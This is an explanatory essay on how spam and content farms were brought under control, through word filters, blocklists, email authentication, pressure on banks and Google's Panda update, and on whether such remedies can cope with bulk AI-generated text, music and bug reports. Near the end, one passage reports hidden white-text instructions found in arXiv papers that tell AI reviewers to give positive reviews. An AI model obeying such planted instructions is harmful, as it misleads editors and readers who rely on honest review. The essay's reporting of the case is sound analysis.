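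Since August 2026, EU law has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Jarovsky explains that generators already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. The rules should make ordinary AI content easier to identify, but a fraudster can use a tool that adds no marks.

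Provenance records are most useful to organisations that control a picture from camera to publication, such as news agencies. They do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who gains nothing from proof that AI made it. They could even hurt a witness whose phone is too old to create them, if viewers learned to distrust every video without a record. Platforms would have to make clear that a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

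## How email spam and content farms were brought under control

Spam and content farms caused trouble through volume, whereas a single forged picture can do serious harm. Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, and content farms are businesses that mass-produce cheap pages to attract search traffic and advertising. Companies eventually stopped most of both from reaching readers, although spammers still send about four messages for every five ordinary ones.

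### Spam's share of email

The filtering company Brightmail estimated that spam grew from under a tenth of email in 2001 to about half in 2003. Spam's share peaked later in the decade. The table uses annual estimates from the security company Kaspersky, the latest from its *Spam and phishing in 2025*.

| Year | Spam's share of email | Spam messages per ordinary message |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85% | 5.7 |
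| 2012 | 72% | 2.6 |
| 2015 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 46% | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 45% | 0.8 |

Most of the fall in spam's share of email came before 2015. The share has changed little since 2021, though it was back up to 53% in November 2025. A falling share does not prove that spammers sent less, because people and businesses may have sent more ordinary email. The figures also count spam sent, most of which nobody reads.

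### The sender's arithmetic

Sending spam pays if:

r × p > c

Here r is the number of sales per message, p is the sender's profit per sale and c is the cost of sending one message.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured r, the share of spam emails that led to a sale, by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Storm's operators sent instructions to some of these computers through others. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in spam that the botnet would have sent anyway. The new links led to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy, where the researchers counted anyone who reached the purchase page as a sale.

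Over 26 days, Storm's machines sent 347.6 million of these pharmacy emails. They led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The orders would have been worth $2,731.88, or about $98 each.

Online pharmacies typically paid spammers a commission of 40 to 50%. At 50%, the sender would have earned $1,366, or about $3.93 per million emails. Botnet owners charged other spammers just under $80 per million, so anyone who hired them for this campaign would have spent nearly $28,000 and lost almost all of it.

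The campaign continued anyway, which led Kanich and colleagues to suspect that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves. The owners would have had to pay a few programmers, but an extra message would have cost them almost nothing. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of the botnet, so they estimated that the whole campaign could bring in $3.5 million a year, half of it in commission. The estimate is rough because chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40 sales instead of 28.

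Recipients bore most of the burden of spam. If a million people each spend one second deleting a message, they lose 278 hours in total, while the sender earns about $4.

Better filters did not immediately reduce spam, because a sender who pays almost nothing per message can send twice as many when a filter halves r. Defenders had to push r × p below c by reducing responses, making messages more expensive to send or preventing spammers from collecting the money.

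### Filtering by word

Early filters looked for suspicious words. The programmer Paul Graham found that filtering on the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but also 1.2% of his ordinary email. Spammers soon got round such filters with spellings like "V1agra", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) explains.

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed calculating from each user's own email how strongly every word indicates spam:

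p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

The word appears b times in B spam messages and g times in G ordinary ones. Doubling g makes the filter less likely to block ordinary email. Graham kept p between 0.01 and 0.99, then combined the 15 words in a message whose values were furthest from 0.5:

P = (p1 × p2 × … × pn) / [p1 × p2 × … × pn + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)]

He treated a message as spam if P was above 0.9.

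Suppose a user has 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. "Prescription" appears 200 times in the spam and five times in the ordinary messages. With ordinary occurrences counted twice, the word's spam probability is p = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0025) = 0.95. If a new message contains "prescription" and "discount", which has a p of 0.99, and no other informative words, the message's overall spam probability, P, is 99.95%. If it also contains a colleague's surname and the name of a shared project, each with a p of 0.01, P falls to 17% and the message reaches the inbox.

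Misspelling a word helps a spammer only briefly. Once the user has marked a few messages containing "V1agra" as spam, the filter's estimate of the probability that a message with that spelling is spam rises to 0.99, because hardly anyone except spammers writes it that way.

The method treats words as independent evidence, but "prescription" and "discount" often appear together in spam, so 99.95% overstates the certainty. This matters little for sorting email, since most messages score close to 0 or 1.

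Graham's filter missed fewer than five in 1,000 spam messages and blocked none of his ordinary email. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports nearly 99% accuracy after two months with a similar filter. Both results come from individuals testing filters on their own email.

Kanich and colleagues gathered broader evidence by having the Storm botnet send its spam to test accounts at large email providers. Of every million pharmacy messages sent to each provider, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The providers combined several defences, so these rates do not measure how much word-based filtering contributed.

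Across all the addresses that Storm targeted, the pharmacy received 30 visits per million emails. If everyone had been as well protected as Gmail's users, nearly half of the people who saw the message would have had to click on it to produce that many visits. Most visitors therefore probably had weaker filters. Graham had predicted that good filters would make spammers stop sending, but spammers could still profit from people without them.

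### Blocklists, authentication and reputation

A blocklist is a list of internet addresses that have sent spam, which mail servers can check before accepting a message. The Composite Blocking List, which Kanich and colleagues studied, was compiled using trap email addresses that no real person used.

Of the 40,864 infected machines that reported deliveries to the researchers' relays, 81% appeared on the list. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive spamming instructions, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half. At most of the email domains that Storm targeted, a machine's spam was less likely to get through after the machine was listed. Some of that decline may have come from filters that had learned to recognise the messages.

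Blocklists also encouraged spammers to build botnets, because they needed a constant supply of computers with clean addresses.

Authentication addresses a different weakness. Email's original rules let senders put any address they like in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder to exploit:

- **SPF:** The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list of servers that may send its email.
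- **DKIM:** The sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC:** The owner publishes instructions for handling messages that fail both checks or pass only for a domain other than the one in the "From" line.

A spammer can still buy a domain and authenticate every message. Email providers therefore also track each sender's reputation, based partly on how often recipients report its messages as spam. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their email, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3%.

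Google reported in 2023 that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users had fallen by 75% since it began requiring some form of authentication the year before. This is good evidence that senders complied, but weaker evidence that spam declined, because spam can be authenticated too. Kaspersky describes fraudsters who create a survey in Google Forms, put their scam in the description and enter victims' addresses as respondents. Google's servers then send the emails, which most spam filters accept as authentic.

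### Pressure on the banks

In 2010 a spammer could replace a domain name for about a dollar and rent a server from a host that ignored complaints for as little as $30 a month, but opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam for *Click Trajectories*, bought goods from the sites and traced the payments to find out which banks provided these accounts. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

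Visa and MasterCard already had the power to intervene. According to Krebs on Security (2012), their contracts prohibit merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. If someone complains, the card network warns the merchant's bank, which must either contest the complaint or stop the sales to avoid escalating fines. A drug or software company could therefore buy a counterfeit of its own product, trace the seller's bank and complain.

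*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 operations that sold pharmaceuticals or counterfeit software and paid spammers and other advertisers a commission. Sellers usually stopped using a payment account within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a seller that had dropped an account.

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
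|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly drove sellers to another bank rather than out of business. Moving was still expensive, because banks held back part of a seller's revenue to cover refunds and fines. A seller that left could lose more than $1 million.

Complaints seem to have worked better against counterfeit software than against pharmacies. Six of the 16 software accounts with complaints had no successful purchases afterwards, compared with eight of the 44 without complaints. Among pharmacy accounts, the figures were four of 32 with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so complaints were not associated with more closures.

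Microsoft began complaining in November 2011, according to slides by Savage (2013), and sellers reported frozen accounts that month. McCoy and colleagues found a forum post announcing that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. This was an exaggeration, since at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products. A Latvian bank that several sellers used also got into trouble that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints did not cause all the disruption.

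Some of the pharmacies adapted by asking customers for photo identification, which helped them spot investigators but drove away real buyers. One advertiser for such a pharmacy said only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised drug sales as sales of groceries or cosmetics. By 2016, payment processors that served counterfeiters were sharing blacklists to screen out test purchases, according to McCoy (2016).

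Complaints to card networks cannot explain most of the early fall in spam's share of email. SpamIt, a large programme that paid spammers to advertise pharmacies, had already closed in autumn 2010, and Microsoft and US marshals had shut down the Rustock botnet in March 2011. Such complaints also do not stop spammers who spread malicious software or demand payment in cryptocurrency.

### How content farms worked

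Content farms had similar economics to email spam, but their revenue came from advertising instead of sales. The best known was Demand Media, a California company that owned the how-to site eHow. In 2009, Demand Media published about 4,000 articles and videos a day.

Poynter (2009) reports that the company estimated how much money an article would make before commissioning it. The company's software looked for phrases that many people searched for and that advertisers would pay to appear beside. A second program worked out what people wanted to know. It might turn "2009 Chevy Corvette" into "cost of 2009 Corvette", according to Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*. People earned 8 cents for each headline they wrote from the keywords, and freelancers typically received $10 to $15 for the article.

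Suppose an article costs $20 and earns $10 per thousand visits, so it needs 2,000 visits to break even. If people search for its topic 500 times a month and 30% click on the top result, the top article gets 150 visits a month and breaks even in just over 13 months. If the article is on the second page of results and only 1% click on it, breaking even takes 33 years.

Google's ranking relied heavily on how well a page matched the words of a search and how many other sites linked to it, because quality is much harder to measure. A poor eHow page could therefore rank highly if it used the searcher's exact words, especially if nobody else had written about the topic.

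### What Panda changed

By early 2011 content farms had reached the top of many search results. In *Seeking to Weed Out Drivel, Google Adjusts Search Engine* (Miller, 2011), the search expert Danny Sullivan called the recent criticism of Google "fairly unprecedented". On 24 February Google announced a change, later known as Panda, that ranked sites with copied or unhelpful content lower.

Google engineers Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts explained the method to *Wired*. People rated sites by answering questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card. The engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the trusted sites from the rest.

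| Date in 2011 | Where Panda applied | Searches noticeably affected |
|---|---|---|
| February | United States | 11.8% |
| April | All searches in English | A further 2% or so in the United States |
| August | Most other languages | Typically 6–9% |

These are Google's own figures, and they measure how many searches changed rather than how much the results improved. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) offers some evidence of improvement. A week earlier, the company had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda did not use data from the extension, yet it affected 84% of the few dozen sites that people blocked most. However, people who installed the extension may not have been typical users. The comparison also leaves out good sites that lost traffic. Some smaller sites, including ones with a lot of advertising, had trouble appearing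 in results, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for*.

The search-analysis firm Sistrix estimated that two content farms, Suite101 and Associated Content, lost more than 90% of their visibility in Google's results in February. eHow initially escaped, and its owner, Demand Media, said that some of its content had risen in the results and some had fallen (Romenesko, *Google tweaks algorithm to reduce visibility of low-quality sites*). In April Google began to take account of which sites users blocked (Google, 2011), and Sistrix estimated that eHow then lost more than half of its visibility. Demand Media disputed the estimate.

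Google's Panda update hurt Demand Media but did not destroy it at once. The company sold shares to the public in January 2011 at $17 each, and by the end of the year they were worth less than half that. It removed about 300,000 articles from its site eHow, but its total revenue kept growing until 2013, helped by a separate business that sold domain names.

### Was this self-correction?

Spam and content farms declined because defenders built remedies and someone paid for them. The problem did not correct itself, since sending spam was still profitable even though readers ignored nearly all of it.

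Companies did much of this work to protect their businesses. Email users could move to a provider with better filters, and counterfeiters were taking Microsoft's customers. Google needed people to trust its search results, although it also earned money from advertisements on content farms. Volunteers and academics contributed too. *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, published in Linux Journal, describes how open-source programmers improved Graham's formulas.

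The remedies gave large companies more power. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes can spot a new spam campaign much sooner than an office with 50, so people have a reason to use the largest services. Anyone who runs their own mail server now depends on Google and Microsoft to accept its messages. A publisher that lost its ranking through Panda had no other search engine of similar size to turn to.

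Spam filters also hide spam without stopping it from being sent, so providers still have to process it and people with poor filters still receive it. Graham pointed out that better filters make each wrongly blocked message more dangerous, because users stop checking their spam folders.

### What made correction possible

The most effective remedies targeted something spammers or content farms could not easily replace. Sellers who advertised through spam could switch domain names in minutes but had few banks to choose from, and content farms had no substitute for Google's traffic. The companies that controlled access to banking and search traffic also had a reason to act, or fines and complaints could push them to.

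Defenders also needed a sign of abuse that was easy to check and hard for spammers to avoid. A spammer could change a few words in a sales message, but the message still had to offer something for sale. A pharmacy could ask buyers for identification to keep investigators out, but it would lose customers. Because spammers kept adapting, defenders had to keep updating their filters and pursuing new payment accounts.

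Mistakes also had to be tolerable. A user can retrieve a legitimate message from the spam folder, so an email provider can filter strictly. But a small publisher that wrongly loses its search traffic may go out of business before anyone notices the error.

Finally, spammers and content farms had thin profit margins. Storm's pharmacy campaign might have earned $1.75 million a year in commission. If better filters had cut sales by 90%, the commission would have fallen to $175,000, probably too little to pay the two or three good programmers that Kanich and colleagues thought the operation needed. But a scam that takes $10,000 from one victim per million emails earns about 2,500 times as much per message as the pharmacy campaign did, so it could survive filters that would put the pharmacy out of business.

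## Whether the old remedies work on AI-generated content

Spam filters and search rankings worked partly because bulk material looked careless. Generative AI makes it easy to produce text and music that seem carefully made. Whether similar remedies can still work depends on how much of this material there is, how much of it reaches people and how hard it is to check.

### How much new content AI produces

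Most estimates rely on detectors, programs that use patterns such as word choice and sentence structure to classify text as human-written or AI-written. A detector can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, and corrected the results for false positives and false negatives. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used only English pages from the same archive and reported the share that one detector flagged. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, examined newly published English articles and averaged the results of three detectors.

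Pangram, which sells AI-text detectors, checked about 75,800 peer reviews written for ICLR, a large AI conference. Without using a detector, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words such as "delves" that had suddenly become more common than their earlier trend predicted. The music figure, reported in SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026), comes from the streaming service Deezer, which scans the tracks it receives.

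| Material | Share written or edited by AI | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected, but the main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 |
| English web pages, July 2026 | 10% | Detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Same detector, but only 10–15% of pages have a date |
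| New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Detectors flagged 1.4–1.8% of human articles and missed 0.1–2% of AI ones |
| Peer reviews for ICLR 2026 | 21% entirely AI-written | Detector flagged none of the 2022 reviews as entirely AI-written |
| Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | At least 13.5% | Misses AI text without the telltale words |
| Tracks uploaded to Deezer, April 2026 | 44% entirely AI-made | An earlier Deezer detector was wrong 0.2% of the time in a laboratory test |

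The two estimates for web pages conflict more than they seem to. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8%, over three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier with the same main detector. Missed pages cannot explain the whole gap, because even if the detector had missed half of the AI-written pages in the earlier study, correcting for that would raise its estimate only to about 18%. The researchers probably also drew the line between human and AI-edited text in different places. The higher false-positive rate in Visokay and colleagues' study suggests a lower threshold for flagging text as AI, which would also catch more lightly edited pages.

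Sources also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. A constant share of new articles can keep raising the share of all pages, but it doesn't obviously explain why the rise sped up. Much of the recent growth may therefore come from pages that are not articles. About four fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the least connected 99% of sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages.

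None of these figures measures AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated content published in bulk. They count a dog-walking service that uses a chatbot to tidy up its home page the same as a site that publishes 1,000 invented recipes a day.

### How much of it people see

AI-generated content makes up a smaller share of what people read and hear than of what gets published. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to them. AI had written or edited 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages on the most connected sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union.

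PageRank also approximates how much time someone who followed links at random would spend on each site. Weighting the pages this way lowers the overall share from 24% to between 16% and 21%. Real readers depend more on search engines and social media, so this is only a rough guide. Graphite says it found in separate research that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, but it has not measured their traffic.

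The gap is much wider in music. AI-made tracks account for less than 3% of listening on Deezer, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Most of that listening is fraud, in which bots play tracks to collect royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If the 85% rate still applied in April 2026, people chose AI tracks for less than 0.5% of all streams.

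This comparison exaggerates listeners' resistance because it sets AI's share of new tracks against its share of all listening, which includes older music. Most new tracks by human musicians attract few listeners too. Still, the figures suggest an old remedy works. Deezer pays no royalties on fraudulent plays, which takes away the uploader's profit, just as complaints to banks did with spam. Yet uploads kept growing. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) reports 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025, and the number reached 75,000 in April 2026. Uploading costs so little that a small chance of payment may be enough to keep people doing it.

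### When checking costs more than producing

Platforms that rank or recommend content can leave most of it unread, but a magazine editor or software maintainer has to look at each submission because any of them might be valuable.

Editors used to reject many submissions within seconds, since people who had put in little effort usually wrote badly or repeated themselves. Language models remove those signs. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. His slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) dissect a security report that described a crash in detail. The crash never happened and the function named as the cause did not exist, but someone had to look at the code to find that out, whereas a spam email is recognizable because it offers something for sale.

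In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. Suppose five volunteers can each spend four hours a week on reports, and a report takes four hours of their combined time. The team can then handle five reports a week. Four arrive each week, one of which describes a real vulnerability, so the team keeps up. Then people start sending worthless AI-written reports that look just as plausible. The table shows what happens if the team handles every report in order of arrival.

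| Reports arriving per week | Real vulnerabilities found per week | Backlog after a year | Wait for a report that arrives then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | None | None |
| 8 | 0.6 | 156 reports | 31 weeks |
| 16 | 0.3 | 572 reports | More than two years |

The same number of real vulnerabilities arrives in every row, but in the last row the team finds fewer than a third of them. If generating a report takes ten minutes, the 12 extra reports take their senders two hours to produce and would take the volunteers 48 hours to review, more than two weeks of their available time. If clumsy wording had let a volunteer reject each of the 12 in 15 minutes, the whole week's reports would have taken 19 hours, which the team could have handled.

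In the example, nobody changes the rules. Since 2023, however, institutions have tried to stop accepting submissions, limit their number, reject them faster or remove the reason for submitting.

### Clarkesworld and Wikipedia

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, pays for stories and accepts submissions from anyone. In the first 20 days of February 2023 it received about 700 ordinary submissions and 500 machine-written ones, many apparently from people who had read that chatbots were an easy way to make money. Its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions on 20 February and reopened them in March with new checks, which he kept secret so spammers could not learn to avoid them.

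The closure shut out every writer for about three weeks, but the alternatives would have done more lasting harm. Clarke rejected a submission fee because it would exclude writers who could not afford it, and he decided against accepting stories only from past submitters because the magazine would lose new authors. The magazine was still open to unknown writers in 2025, so combining software with human reading had worked. However, the early machine-written stories were bad enough for an editor to recognise quickly, so this success is little evidence of how the magazine would cope with good ones.

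Wikipedia struggled with the time its volunteers spent deleting articles. A deletion discussion normally lasts a week, while a chatbot can write an article in under a minute. In August 2025, editors of the English edition adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete a page without discussion if it shows clear signs that a model wrote it and nobody reviewed the text. These signs include phrases addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that do not exist.

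These signs are easy to check and hard to dispute, so mistakes are unlikely, but they catch only the most careless contributors. Someone who deletes the chatbot's opening sentence and checks that the references exist can avoid the rule, and it will catch less text as models invent fewer references. Editors have since relied more on prohibition, and in March 2026 they banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for copy-editing one's own text. The ban gives editors a reason to remove AI text once they find it but does not help them find it. It also excludes careful contributors who used a model for a first draft and checked every line.

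### Rationing at arXiv

Researchers share papers on the free repository arXiv before peer review. Volunteer moderators check only that a paper is of scholarly interest and in the right category. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. A model can easily write a passable survey of existing papers, because a survey needs no new results.

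The rule passed the work of judging such papers from moderators to journals and conferences, but other submissions kept growing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the repository received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Since 1 October 2026, nobody has been allowed more than two submissions a month in any field. Rejected papers count towards the limit, 闻乐 (2026) notes in a report for the Chinese site QbitAI, so authors have a reason not to submit work that is unlikely to pass.

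Submissions to the repository's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Some of the AI category's growth must reflect interest in AI as a subject rather than the use of AI to write papers. The limit applies however a paper was written, so moderators don't have to decide whether a person or AI wrote it.

Prachee Avasthi, a biologist who campaigns for open science, objects that how much science enters the record now depends on moderators' time instead of how much science people do. Avasthi (2026) points out that someone whose software runs analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days. The limit excludes such researchers even if all their papers are good. The 2025 rule is harsher on people outside the usual venues, since a junior researcher with an unconventional position paper may never get it past peer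 review. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while the repository improves its tools. Two months is too short to tell whether the limit has raised quality or only delayed papers.

### How curl's problem changed

In 2019 the curl project began paying people who found security flaws. By July 2025 it was receiving about two reports a week, of which roughly 20% were AI slop and only 5% described real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day, though public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

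Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the slop had almost disappeared and 15 to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, even though people were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. These projects had not all stopped paying rewards at the same time, so much of the improvement probably came from better models rather than from the old remedy of removing the profit.

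In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg, whom Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. At a 15% success rate, that is about one real vulnerability a week, compared with about one every ten weeks in early 2025. The team now found a real flaw in every six or seven reports, rather than one in 20. Yet its workload grew because there were more reports, good ones take longer to check, and the team had to fix the real flaws. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the project cannot ignore accurate reports just because people used AI to write them.

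Filters for low quality cannot solve this problem, so the project has made more of the work public. Since 26 October, people have had to report minor flaws on an open website where anyone can help assess and fix them, a change Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Attackers can read the reports too, so users are exposed for slightly longer. Ending payments may also have put off some highly skilled researchers, as Stenberg had expected.

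The open policy brought in helpers, many of them using AI. By late November the project had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. The number of reviewers in the queue example is therefore not fixed, since AI can bring in people to help with the queue as well as lengthen it. But someone experienced still has to approve their work, and in October Stenberg had already limited each contributor to two open code changes (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). The latest *Daniel's week* (2026) reports that on 5 December the project had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and had postponed another 25 AI findings until after its next release.

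### Using AI as the filter

If AI has made content easier to produce, it might also make it easier to check. Suppose the volunteers in the example use a model that discards 90% of the worthless AI reports but also 10% of the others. When 16 reports arrive in a week, it passes 1.2 of the 12 worthless ones and 3.6 of the other four. Checking these takes about 19 hours, so the team can keep up, but it misses one real vulnerability in ten. If the number of reports doubles again to 32, with all of the increase worthless, the work rises to nearly 26 hours and the backlog returns. The filter has to keep improving as volume grows, as spam filters did.

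A filter's error rate can be far higher in use than in tests. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, apparently often because of the page's template. Researchers can subtract such errors from an average, but that doesn't help an editor decide whether a particular story was wrongly flagged.

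These mistakes affect some writers more than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that the detectors classified an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but an accusation is still hard to disprove. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

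Judging quality directly avoids the question of who wrote something. In November Anthropic scanned curl's code at the project's request and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the flaw described in the report. The scan was good at finding errors but poor at identifying which ones mattered, and maintainers needed days to sort them. Maintainers also use AI tools to review proposed changes to the code, though a person still approves each change.

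People can also manipulate an AI filter. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers on arXiv containing hidden instructions to give a positive review, typically in white text or tiny print. A human reviewer would not notice the instructions, but a model reading the file might follow them. Dishonest authors therefore have a reason to manipulate a filter that decides alone. It is safer to let the model set the order in which people read submissions, because a good one ranked near the bottom may still get read.

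### Training on AI output

Some people expect the growth of AI-generated content to limit itself because models trained on AI-generated text get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate replacement text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

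When each new model learns from text the last one wrote, rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions a certain bird, and the next model learns from 100 sentences. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them mentions the bird, in which case no later model can learn about it from its predecessor. Errors also accumulate, because each model copies the previous one's mistakes and adds its own.

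The severe collapse depended on discarding the original data at every step. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For a simple statistical model that fits a line, they calculated how the error grows over n generations, where E is the error of the first:

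replacing the data: E × n

keeping all the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each model learns only from the previous model's output, the error after ten generations is ten times its original size. Keeping all the earlier data holds it to 1.55 times after ten generations, and to no more than 1.65 times however many follow. In experiments with small language models, performance also deteriorated when new output replaced the earlier data, but not when the earlier data were kept.

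Developers are in the second situation. They can keep using Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008, and they can also filter new pages and pay people to write. The AI-written share of the web rose from almost nothing to about a quarter while models kept improving, so any harm has been too small to stop progress. But old archives don't cover events after 2022, so developers still need reliable new writing. Visokay and colleagues also warn that models trained on today's web may write less and less like people.

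Even a severe model collapse would do little to slow bulk content, because it would harm developers of future models rather than the people publishing the content. A content farm can keep using a model that already works, and a downloaded model will write as well in ten years as it does today. Spam declined when defenders made it unprofitable for senders, but model collapse doesn't change a publisher's costs or income.
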